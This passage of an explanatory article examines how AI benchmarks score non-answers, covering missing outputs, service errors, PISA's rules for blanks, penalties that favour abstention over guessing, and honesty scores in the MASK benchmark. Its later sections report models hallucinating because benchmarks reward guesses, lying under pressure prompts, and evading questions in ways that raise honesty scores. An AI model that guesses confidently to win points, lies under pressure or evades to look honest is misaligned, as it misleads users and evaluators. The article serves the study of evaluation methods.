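Reweighting moved the effect by just 0.03 points, but it can only correct for the features that Wang recorded, so the gaps may still matter. The last row allows for gaps that depend on the missing results themselves, and it ranges from removing 12% of confident failures to removing 73%. Wang used a moderate setting, so the full worst-case bounds would be wider. Outside control reduces failures under every treatment that Wang reports, but the size of the reduction would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to pay for such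 software.

MIRROR's failure rate also depends on how Wang counts deliberate non-answers. A part that the model hands off stays in the denominator but does not count as a failure, so a system that handed off everything would have a failure rate of 0%. Forcing hand-offs therefore lowers the rate partly because of this counting rule. Wang also estimates the share of parts that end up right once someone has dealt with the handed-off ones. If whoever receives them is right about half the time, as in Wang's own data, outside control raises that share from 37.3% to 47.5%, a smaller improvement than the failure rates suggest.

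Coverage can fall to zero. Every request to Qwen-3-235B failed, and Wang excluded the model. A valid-only average would have required dividing by zero, while a zero-filled accuracy score would have ranked the model last without any evidence of its accuracy.

### Omni-StoryBench and incomplete outputs

*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Omni-StoryBench, which asks a system to continue a children's picture book. For each of 900 pages, the system must produce the next page's illustration, its narration and a line of speech for one of the characters. The researchers tested 32 systems, some of which often left out one or more of the three.

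The main scores are valid-only, meaning each measure averages only the pages for which the system produced the required output. The researchers chart the frequency of missing outputs separately and also report results with missing outputs scored as zero. The valid-only scores measure the quality of the outputs a system produces, while the zero-filled scores also penalize it for the pages it failed to complete.

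Systems that pair a strong vision-language model with separate image and speech generators had the highest quality and also completed their pages reliably. By the coverage identity, zero-filling should widen their lead over less reliable systems. Reversals between the two rankings are more likely among systems that use one model for all or most of the outputs, because their quality and completeness both varied a lot.

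When a task has several parts, valid-only scoring can score each part on a different set of pages. If a system returns narration for all 900 pages but illustrations for only 300, its text score covers three times as many pages as its image score, and the measure of how well the three outputs fit together covers at most 300. The overall figure averages seven measures, so for an unreliable system it can combine results from quite different sets of pages.

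The language models that judge the outputs give scores from 1 to 10, so zero-filling scores a missing illustration below the worst possible one. Whether no picture is worse than a terrible picture depends on what the reader wants the book for.

### Items never run, and replies that arrive empty

Some questions have no outcome because the evaluator never put them to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified when evaluating its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Coverage was 95.4%, so the worst-case bounds are 4.6 points apart. A model that solved 70% of the 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set. That range is narrower than model B's, but wider than the half-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same benchmark.

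Leaving such problems out is more sensible than scoring them as zero, since no model attempted them. But they may be harder than average, because a program that is hard to install in a test environment could also be hard to repair. If so, the valid-only average would be slightly too high. Publishing the list of omitted problems would let others score their own models on the remaining 477.

Empty and incomplete replies can lower an average far more. Epoch AI ran several open models (which anyone can download and host) on GPQA Diamond through different providers' servers. It retried each question up to three times after an error and scored any remaining error as a failure. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

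Some providers returned rate-limit errors. Others sent empty or truncated replies although the model had not reached its length limit, or imposed a lower limit than they advertised. If a provider's complete replies were about 80% right, a score of 40% would mean that only half of the replies arrived complete. (A faulty installation can also make the answers themselves worse, so coverage may have been higher than that.)

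Zero was a reasonable score in this experiment because Epoch AI was testing the providers, and a provider that returns nothing has failed. For its regular leaderboard, Epoch AI clears the errors before it reports a score, except in extreme cases. It also found that providers served the newly released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. An evaluator who scores errors as zero will therefore tend to underrate new models when public interest in them is greatest.

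Rerunning failed requests is usually the best remedy because it replaces assumed results with observed ones. If model B's 10 service errors occurred at random, a rerun should produce about six right answers, two wrong ones and two more refusals. B's zero-filled score would then rise to about 62%, the same score that dropping the errors gives.

Rerunning a test under the same settings won't fix replies cut off by a length limit. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers of a later model, GLM-5.2, in August and found that tight limits cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning. In one test, the most restrictive providers scored half the reference result or less. The lost replies presumably came mostly from questions that needed long reasoning. A valid-only average would then reflect the model's performance on the easier part of the test, while a zero-filled average would mostly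 reflect the effect of the length limit.

### The case for scoring a non-answer as zero

The best general argument for counting non-answers as zero is that a model cannot raise its zero-filled score by declining to answer. If model B had refused the 14 questions it got wrong, its valid-only average would have risen from 80% to 100% without it answering any more questions correctly. Its zero-filled average would have stayed at 56%.

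JMed48k, the benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, has a fixed denominator, so a model's own behaviour can't determine which questions count. Xun and colleagues scored all 21 models on the same 9,905 text-only questions, and the 20 models that accept images on the same 2,579 questions with images. They excluded 93 faulty questions, but the denominator is still fixed because the exclusions follow from the health ministry's decisions and apply equally to every model.

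A low score is hard to interpret when unreadable answers count as incorrect. On text-only questions, the medical model Hulu-Med 7B scored 29.7%, while the smaller Hulu-Med 4B scored 35.8%. The larger model may have less medical knowledge, or it may more often give answers that the scoring software can't read. Readers can't tell which from the averages.

How much a single zero lowers the average also depends on how the evaluator combines subjects. Xun and colleagues average the scores for 11 professions with equal weight, regardless of how many questions each has. For public health nurses, the published percentages fit a set of 36 questions with images. If a service error left one of those questions without a result, counting it as zero would lower that profession's score by about 2.8 points and the overall score for questions with images by 0.25 points. In a plain average over all 2,579 questions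 with images, the same zero would lower the overall score by 0.04 points, about a sixth as much.

Another argument for counting non-answers as zero is based on the needs of the person asking. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and set weighted criteria for what a good reply should contain. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the final reply meets, averaged over three attempts.

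An empty final reply scores 0, because silence is not a safe default for someone in a crisis. The cause of the silence, whether a filter, a bug or an overloaded server, makes no difference to the user. If a model meets 75% of the weighted criteria on each of two attempts and returns nothing on the third, its score for that conversation averages 50%.

Without the explicit rule, a grader that applied the criteria literally could also give an empty reply credit on those that reward restraint, such as avoiding harmful content or not moralising. Rein and colleagues report that their rule affects the scores of only three models. Such a rule can matter in principle but change little in practice because, by the coverage identity, the zero-filled and valid-only averages are almost the same when nearly every reply arrives.

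Zero is the right score for a non-answer when the result is meant to report what a user or examiner received and the product under test caused the non-answer. The case for zero is weaker when the test reaches the model through a research connection that real users don't use, because outages on that connection don't predict outages for them. Zero is the wrong score when estimating what a model knows or could do, because refusing a question doesn't show that the model would have answered it incorrectly.

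### How PISA treats blank answers

Designers of school tests have faced a similar problem for decades. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, distinguishes several kinds of blank answer. The *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) calls a question "omitted" if the student left it blank but answered a later one, and "not reached" if the student answered neither it nor anything after it in that part of the test.

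PISA 2015 scored omitted questions as incorrect but treated questions a student did not reach by the end of a test session as if the student had never received them. Earlier rounds had scored unreached questions as incorrect too. In 2015, the number of unreached questions went into the statistical model that estimates proficiency, alongside background facts such as the student's country of birth, so the estimate could still reflect any link between running out of time and ability.

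A worked example in the OECD report, using one country's results, offers some support for scoring omissions as wrong, because students who skipped a mathematics question performed much like those who got it wrong. The 227 of 847 students who left the question blank averaged 2.33 points on the block of questions it belonged to, compared with 2.88 for students who answered it wrongly and 7.55 for those who got it fully right. Scoring the blanks as wrong gives the question a success rate of 45.6%, while dropping them would raise it to 62.3%.

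However, students also omit questions for reasons other than ignorance. In reading, they omitted 3.9% of questions in the first quarter of the test and 6.7% in the last. Tiredness or lack of time probably explains the rise. Harder questions at the end can't explain it, because PISA rotates the order of the material between students.

The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) makes the same basic division, excluding questions that students did not reach and counting omitted ones as incorrect. Replies in an invalid form, such as two choices where the question allows one, also count as incorrect. If the question malfunctioned or a human marker's code is missing, the response is reclassified as not reached, so the fault doesn't count against the student.

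PISA's rules would probably exclude model B's 10 service errors, like malfunctioning questions, and count its 20 refusals as wrong, like omissions. B would then score 56 out of 90, or 62.2%, level with model A. Excluding service errors also makes sense for AI models, but counting refusals as wrong makes sense only if the score is meant to show what B delivers, because AI refusals, unlike students' omissions, don't seem to indicate inability to answer. Students who left the PISA question blank did poorly on the questions around it, whereas Fable 5 refused many medical questions that comparable models answered correctly.

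## Does a zero for "I don't know" reward guessing?

Scoring "I don't know" as zero prevents a model from raising its average by declining to answer, but it rewards guessing. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows 60 of the answers and has no idea about the other 40. If it says "I don't know" 40 times, it scores 60%. If it guesses at random instead, it gets about 10 more right and scores about 70%, but it also gives about 30 wrong answers that look just like the correct ones.

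### When a guess pays

Let q be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They assume that each question has a right answer and a finite number of plausible replies. At least one reply must then have some chance of being right, and giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance is.

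A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0, a guess is worth

q − L × (1 − q)

points on average. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain: guessing would be worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average value of a guess with a 60% chance |
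|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 and the 60% guess earns 0.6, so the model should again abstain. The two scales always rank models the same way, because subtracting t from a score and dividing by 1 − t converts the second scale into the first. (Here, (0.6 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = −0.6.)

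Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system should classify an input only when its chance of being right is above a threshold that depends on the penalties for errors and rejections.

Exams for people often penalize wrong answers too. On a five-option question, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold for answering at 20%, which is a blind guesser's chance of success. Random guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and should still guess.

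### How many benchmarks give no credit?

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different wrong titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, attribute hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They show mathematically that errors arise even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate on such facts is at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

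Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps. But developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks penalize the admission. They examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine give "I don't know" essentially no credit. These include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, where saying "I don't know" and submitting a broken fix both score zero.

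The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user would probably earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors could earn 5 or 6. So even here, a model may score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know".

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the selection favours famous ones. HELM, the collection that supplied half of them, has hundreds of other tests, and in some of those "can't tell" is the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how closely models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would score perfectly on that measure.

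Giving no credit for "I don't know" is also more reasonable for some of these tests than for others. A programmer who runs automatic checks on every proposed repair loses only a little time on a bad one. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event usually has no automatic way to catch a wrong answer.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, separates abstentions from errors by grading each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this marking scheme in which a reply is correct if it contains all the essential information in the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model hedges, so "It was probably 1971, but I'm not sure"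 is an error if the right year is 1972. A reply that lacks some of the essential information but doesn't contradict the reference answer counts as not attempted.

The three grades make little difference if people quote only the share of correct answers, as they often do. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures.

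| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Incorrect | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct, as a share of attempts | 43% | 21% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The two models tie if the scoring deducts about 0.08 points for each wrong answer, and GPT-5-mini leads if the penalty is any larger. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice if an error does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

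The researchers then told both models to make their best guess instead of abstaining. GPT-5-mini now answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from abstaining, not from knowing less. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, which means the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

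This comparison also complicates the argument that accuracy scores drive developers' choices. OpenAI released a model that abstains far more than o4-mini, even though this lowered its accuracy on OpenAI's own benchmark. Accuracy scores may still encourage developers to build models that guess, but they evidently aren't the only influence.

### A method that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

To test the incentive on stronger models, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether the answers agree. The software returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

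In one set of runs, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated the scoring rule, a setup Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. Each cell below gives the model's ordinary score, then its score with the agreement check. A score of 1 would mean every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
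|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no stated rule, the agreement check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But the check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers, calculated by subtracting its penalized score from its accuracy, fell from 44% to 14%.

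Once the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every score in the table. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. But the second column of figures shows that the penalty is enough to favour the check even when the prompt is unchanged. Stating the rule also gives the model a chance to adapt. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the one-point penalty for errors, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt included an instruction to guess.

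Abstaining is pointless under the rule in the "accuracy, rule stated" column, so the researchers replaced the agreement check there with a prompt that asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points. The prompt stated the rule, but without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero at both levels, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

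The experiment shows which method a developer would choose to get the highest score, but not how developers actually choose or whether training models against penalized scores would make them hallucinate less. The arithmetic showing that the incentive exists is nearly conclusive, but the incentive's effect on the models that companies release is still a plausible inference.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

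Open rubrics would work best if models could read a threshold and act on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on small open models in November. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Moon also tested several others with up to 32 billion.

The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below a threshold, say 75%, and tells it that an abstention earns that percentage of the credit for a correct answer. In some runs, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, though it should have gone up.

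| Model | Abstention at thresholds of 50% and 90%, rule only | Abstention at thresholds of 50% and 90%, rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 main versions | 24%, 19% | 93%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80%, 68% | 97%, 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8%, 3% | 82%, 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66%, 66% | 79%, 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 19% | 63%, 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17%, 14% | 38%, 41% |

A rate of 93% has little room to rise, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and moved by only about 3 points. Without any scoring rule, the line still raised average abstention from 4% to 54%. Moon can't say whether naming the reply or restricting the format caused the increase, although an instruction only to be brief lowered abstention.

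Moon also compared responses to the same question at different thresholds. A model that applies a threshold to a fixed level of confidence should never decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 75%. With the rule alone, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst did it on 40%.

The models may not know how likely they are to be right, so Moon gave them the probability. Moon showed each model its own answer with a stated chance of being correct, such as 80%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% threshold. On a scale where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but without a supplied probability they hardly changed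 their abstentions when the threshold moved, so being able to use a stated probability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use its own.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the response into an estimated probability, and returned the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. With a 50% threshold, this procedure answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right, whereas the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7%. But the conversion has to be calibrated on questions with known answers. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the procedure sometimes did worse than abstaining from everything.

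Training helped only partly. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at the 75% threshold. Without that request, the first version answered about 1%.

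So a small open model that often says "I abstain" may only be responding to the wording of the prompt. Before crediting it with weighing the risk of error, an evaluator needs to vary the threshold and see whether its decisions change sensibly. An evaluator can deduct points for errors whether or not the model understands the rule, so Moon's results don't undermine the penalty itself.

The results may not carry over to frontier models. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four large models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. The wording was the same at 50%, 75% and 90%, so the number itself must have caused the change, at least above 50%. The models still adjusted too little, since their scores were negative under heavy penalties. Moon also cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions under a threshold of only 10%, which is far too often for a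 rule that permits almost any guess.

Neither Moon nor Kalai and colleagues tested whether frontier models' decisions on individual questions stay consistent across thresholds, whether an "I abstain" line would outweigh the number, or what the models would do with a given probability. The four models in the Nature experiment are at least a generation behind current models. Both papers use short factual questions, so we can't infer much from them about long reports or agent tasks, where a model might be sure of some parts and not others.

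### The AA-Omniscience Index

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 50. The evaluator then insists on answers to those 50, and the model gets 10 right and 40 wrong. If "I don't know" scores zero, the model's original score was 40%, and it would have scored 50% by answering every question.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a score under which this model does better by abstaining. Their test, run by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't say how much better. A grader then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and the index is

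100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a).

The example model scores 100 × (40 − 10) ÷ 100 = 30. If it had answered every question, getting 50 right and 50 wrong, it would have scored 0. The index applies a penalty of L = 1 to each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, even though its accuracy of 36% was lower than the 39% reached by GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which puts its score at about −10.

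Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and rank fourth. They reply that no model did this, and that even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of a model that always abstained.

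They also report a hallucination rate, i ÷ (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right. For the example model, it is 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. This rate is easy to misread because a model can lower it by answering very few questions. The lowest rate in a recent listing by Artificial Analysis is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for tasks that need knowledge.

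The grader also assigns "not attempted" to refusals and empty replies, so when a safety filter blocks a model's answer, the model gets the same neutral 0 as one that admits it doesn't know. This is a smaller penalty than a 0 on an accuracy test, where 0 is the worst possible result, but it still doesn't distinguish caution from a fault.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

Two models can give the same answer with very different doubts behind it. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that takes these doubts into account. The evaluator adds "I don't know" to the options and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each one. In its basic form the score is

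(P_right − P_wrong) × (1 − P_idk),

where P_right is the probability on the right option, P_wrong the total on all the wrong ones, and P_idk the probability on "I don't know". It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts everything on "I don't know" gets 0.

In Burns's example, two models each put 40% probability on the right option. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Both would get full marks on an accuracy test, because each puts more on the right option than on any other.

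If an evaluator gives P_right a weight of 1 and P_wrong a weight of L in the first bracket, a committed answer scores higher than abstaining when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), the same threshold as before.

Burns deliberately did not design a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. If a model believes option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, its expected score is 0.04 for reporting those probabilities and 0.20 for claiming to be 100% sure of A. Burns wanted to reward abstention over confident error, and the score does that below the threshold, but above it the score rewards a model for exaggerating its confidence.

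Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks and found that on half of them every model scored below zero, which he reads as a strong tendency to hallucinate. The number of options explains part of this. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on a four-option question and 0 on a two-option question. Scores on two-option benchmarks, such as COPA and PIQA, were slightly above zero. Burns notes that tests with more options have lower ceilings, so comparisons between models on one benchmark are safer than comparisons between benchmarks.

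The score also requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and it doesn't directly apply to free-text answers.

### Knowledge-aware refusal

A score that includes a penalty reflects both how much a model knows and how well it chooses when to abstain. Pan and colleagues try to measure only the second, which they call knowledge-aware refusal. They use "refusal" to mean abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of abstaining on a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

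An evaluator can't see these probabilities in a single set of replies, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice. In the first pass the model may abstain. In the second, they make it answer the questions it declined. For the example model, this gives four counts:

| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained in the first pass | 10 | 40 |

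They then assume that each question has two hidden values, one for the model's tendency to abstain and one for its tendency to err, and that these pairs follow a two-dimensional bell curve. They find the correlation ρ that best reproduces the four counts and convert it to the index with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2). In this example, ρ is 0.81 and the index is 0.80. If the model had abstained at random, each count would have been 25 and the index would have been 0.

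Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all now old, and several ranked quite differently on different measures. The last column here shows the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, calculated from their figures.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Abstained | Refusal Index | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 | 3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 | −3 points |
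| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 | 12 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 | −26 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 | −43 points |

When the researchers changed the prompt to make models more or less cautious, the index moved much less than accuracy, the abstention rate or combinations of the two. This supports their claim that the index measures a fairly stable skill, but it also means that the index doesn't show whether a model abstains too often. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only one question in fifty correctly, yet it shares the top score with Claude Sonnet 4.

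Pan and colleagues list several limitations. The model must follow instructions well enough to abstain in one pass and answer in the other. The signal is weak, so the index needs large test sets. (For Gemma-3-12B, the published estimate of 0.25 lies outside its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19, presumably because of a mistake in the table.) The index also may not suit refusals on safety grounds. A biology filter that blocks easy questions would look like very poor self-knowledge, even though the model made no judgement about what it knew.

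### Who should set the penalty?

The choice of penalty can decide which model wins. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, at 67.2%, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also guessed wrongly more often, and the two models came out level on the index. Their hallucination rates imply that 23.8% of Fable 5.1's replies and 22.0% of Fable 5's were wrong, which is enough to recalculate the result for other penalties. (Both sets of figures include answers from fallback models.)

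| Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Fable 5.1 is better for users who can tolerate errors, and Fable 5 is better for those who can't. If each wrong answer were penalized 3 points, both would score lower than a model that never answered.

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more damage than an invented expansion of an obscure acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but give no numbers. Anthropic has reported a "net score" with a penalty of 1, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than no penalty but not right for every purpose. They propose stating the penalty in the prompt and testing each model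 at several penalty levels. Burns also suggests testing a range of weights, but leaves open how to choose values for a particular use.

Stating the penalty has a drawback. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. Such a test can also measure whether a model takes more care, without being told to, over a question about lift safety than over one about an acronym. The three-way division Kalai and colleagues use is also deliberately crude. A grader has to force a reply like "I'd guess 1971, but check" into one of the three grades, even though it may be the most useful reply.

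The person who would be harmed by a wrong answer is best placed to set the penalty for it. A hospital, for example, can roughly estimate its own risks before it tests a product. A public leaderboard serves readers with very different risks, so it does better to publish the shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers and let readers apply their own penalty, as in the table above. This recalculation assumes that the model would behave the same way under any penalty. But GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on 63% of questions to answering nearly all of them after one added instruction, so a buyer for whom errors would be very harmful should rerun the test with their own penalty stated in the prompt.

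## When does a refusal pass for honesty, safety or fairness?

When a test penalizes errors, "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one. But many tests of honesty, safety and fairness count only bad content, such as lies, dangerous instructions or stereotypes, so a reply with no content, such as a refusal, gets the best possible score.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 prompts that tempt it to lie. The model answers honestly 30 times, lies 30 times and evades the question 40 times. The evaluator could report the model's honesty as 30% (the share of all prompts it answered honestly), 50% (the share it answered honestly when it didn't evade) or 70% (the share of all prompts on which it didn't lie).

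| Measure | Calculation | This model | A model that returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without a lie | (30 + 40) ÷ 100 | 70% | 100% |
| Honest answers among real answers | 30 ÷ 60 | 50% | Undefined |
| Honest answers among all prompts | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% | 0% |

The first measure would stay at 70% even if the model evaded the 30 questions it now answers honestly. It also ranks this model above one that answers honestly 65 times and lies 35 times, which scores 65%, although the second model tells 35 more truths and only 5 more lies. That ranking is right only if a lie does at least seven times as much harm as an honest answer does good.

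### Evasion in the MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is inaccurate but isn't lying. To detect lies, they wrote 1,500 examples with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as an employer's wish to hide an awkward fact. In most cases they also asked about the same fact neutrally, several times. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated those answers as the model's belief and counted a statement under pressure that contradicted it as a lie.

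Ren and colleagues put evasive replies, and cases where the model had no consistent belief, in a separate category that doesn't count as lying. Their honesty score, the first measure in the table above, is 1 minus the share of lies. The last three columns here are calculated from their published shares of honest answers and lies.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest among real answers |
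|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best honesty score of the 32 models in the full results because it lied least. It also gave the fewest honest answers. It got only 23% of the facts right, so it probably had no stable belief to contradict on many questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have similar headline honesty scores, but Claude gave honest answers more than twice as often.

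The scoring also affects one of the paper's main findings, that models trained with more computing power get lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Small models more often lack a consistent belief, which raises their scores. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as lying. So the paper gives good evidence that larger models are no more honest than smaller ones, but weaker evidence that they are less honest.

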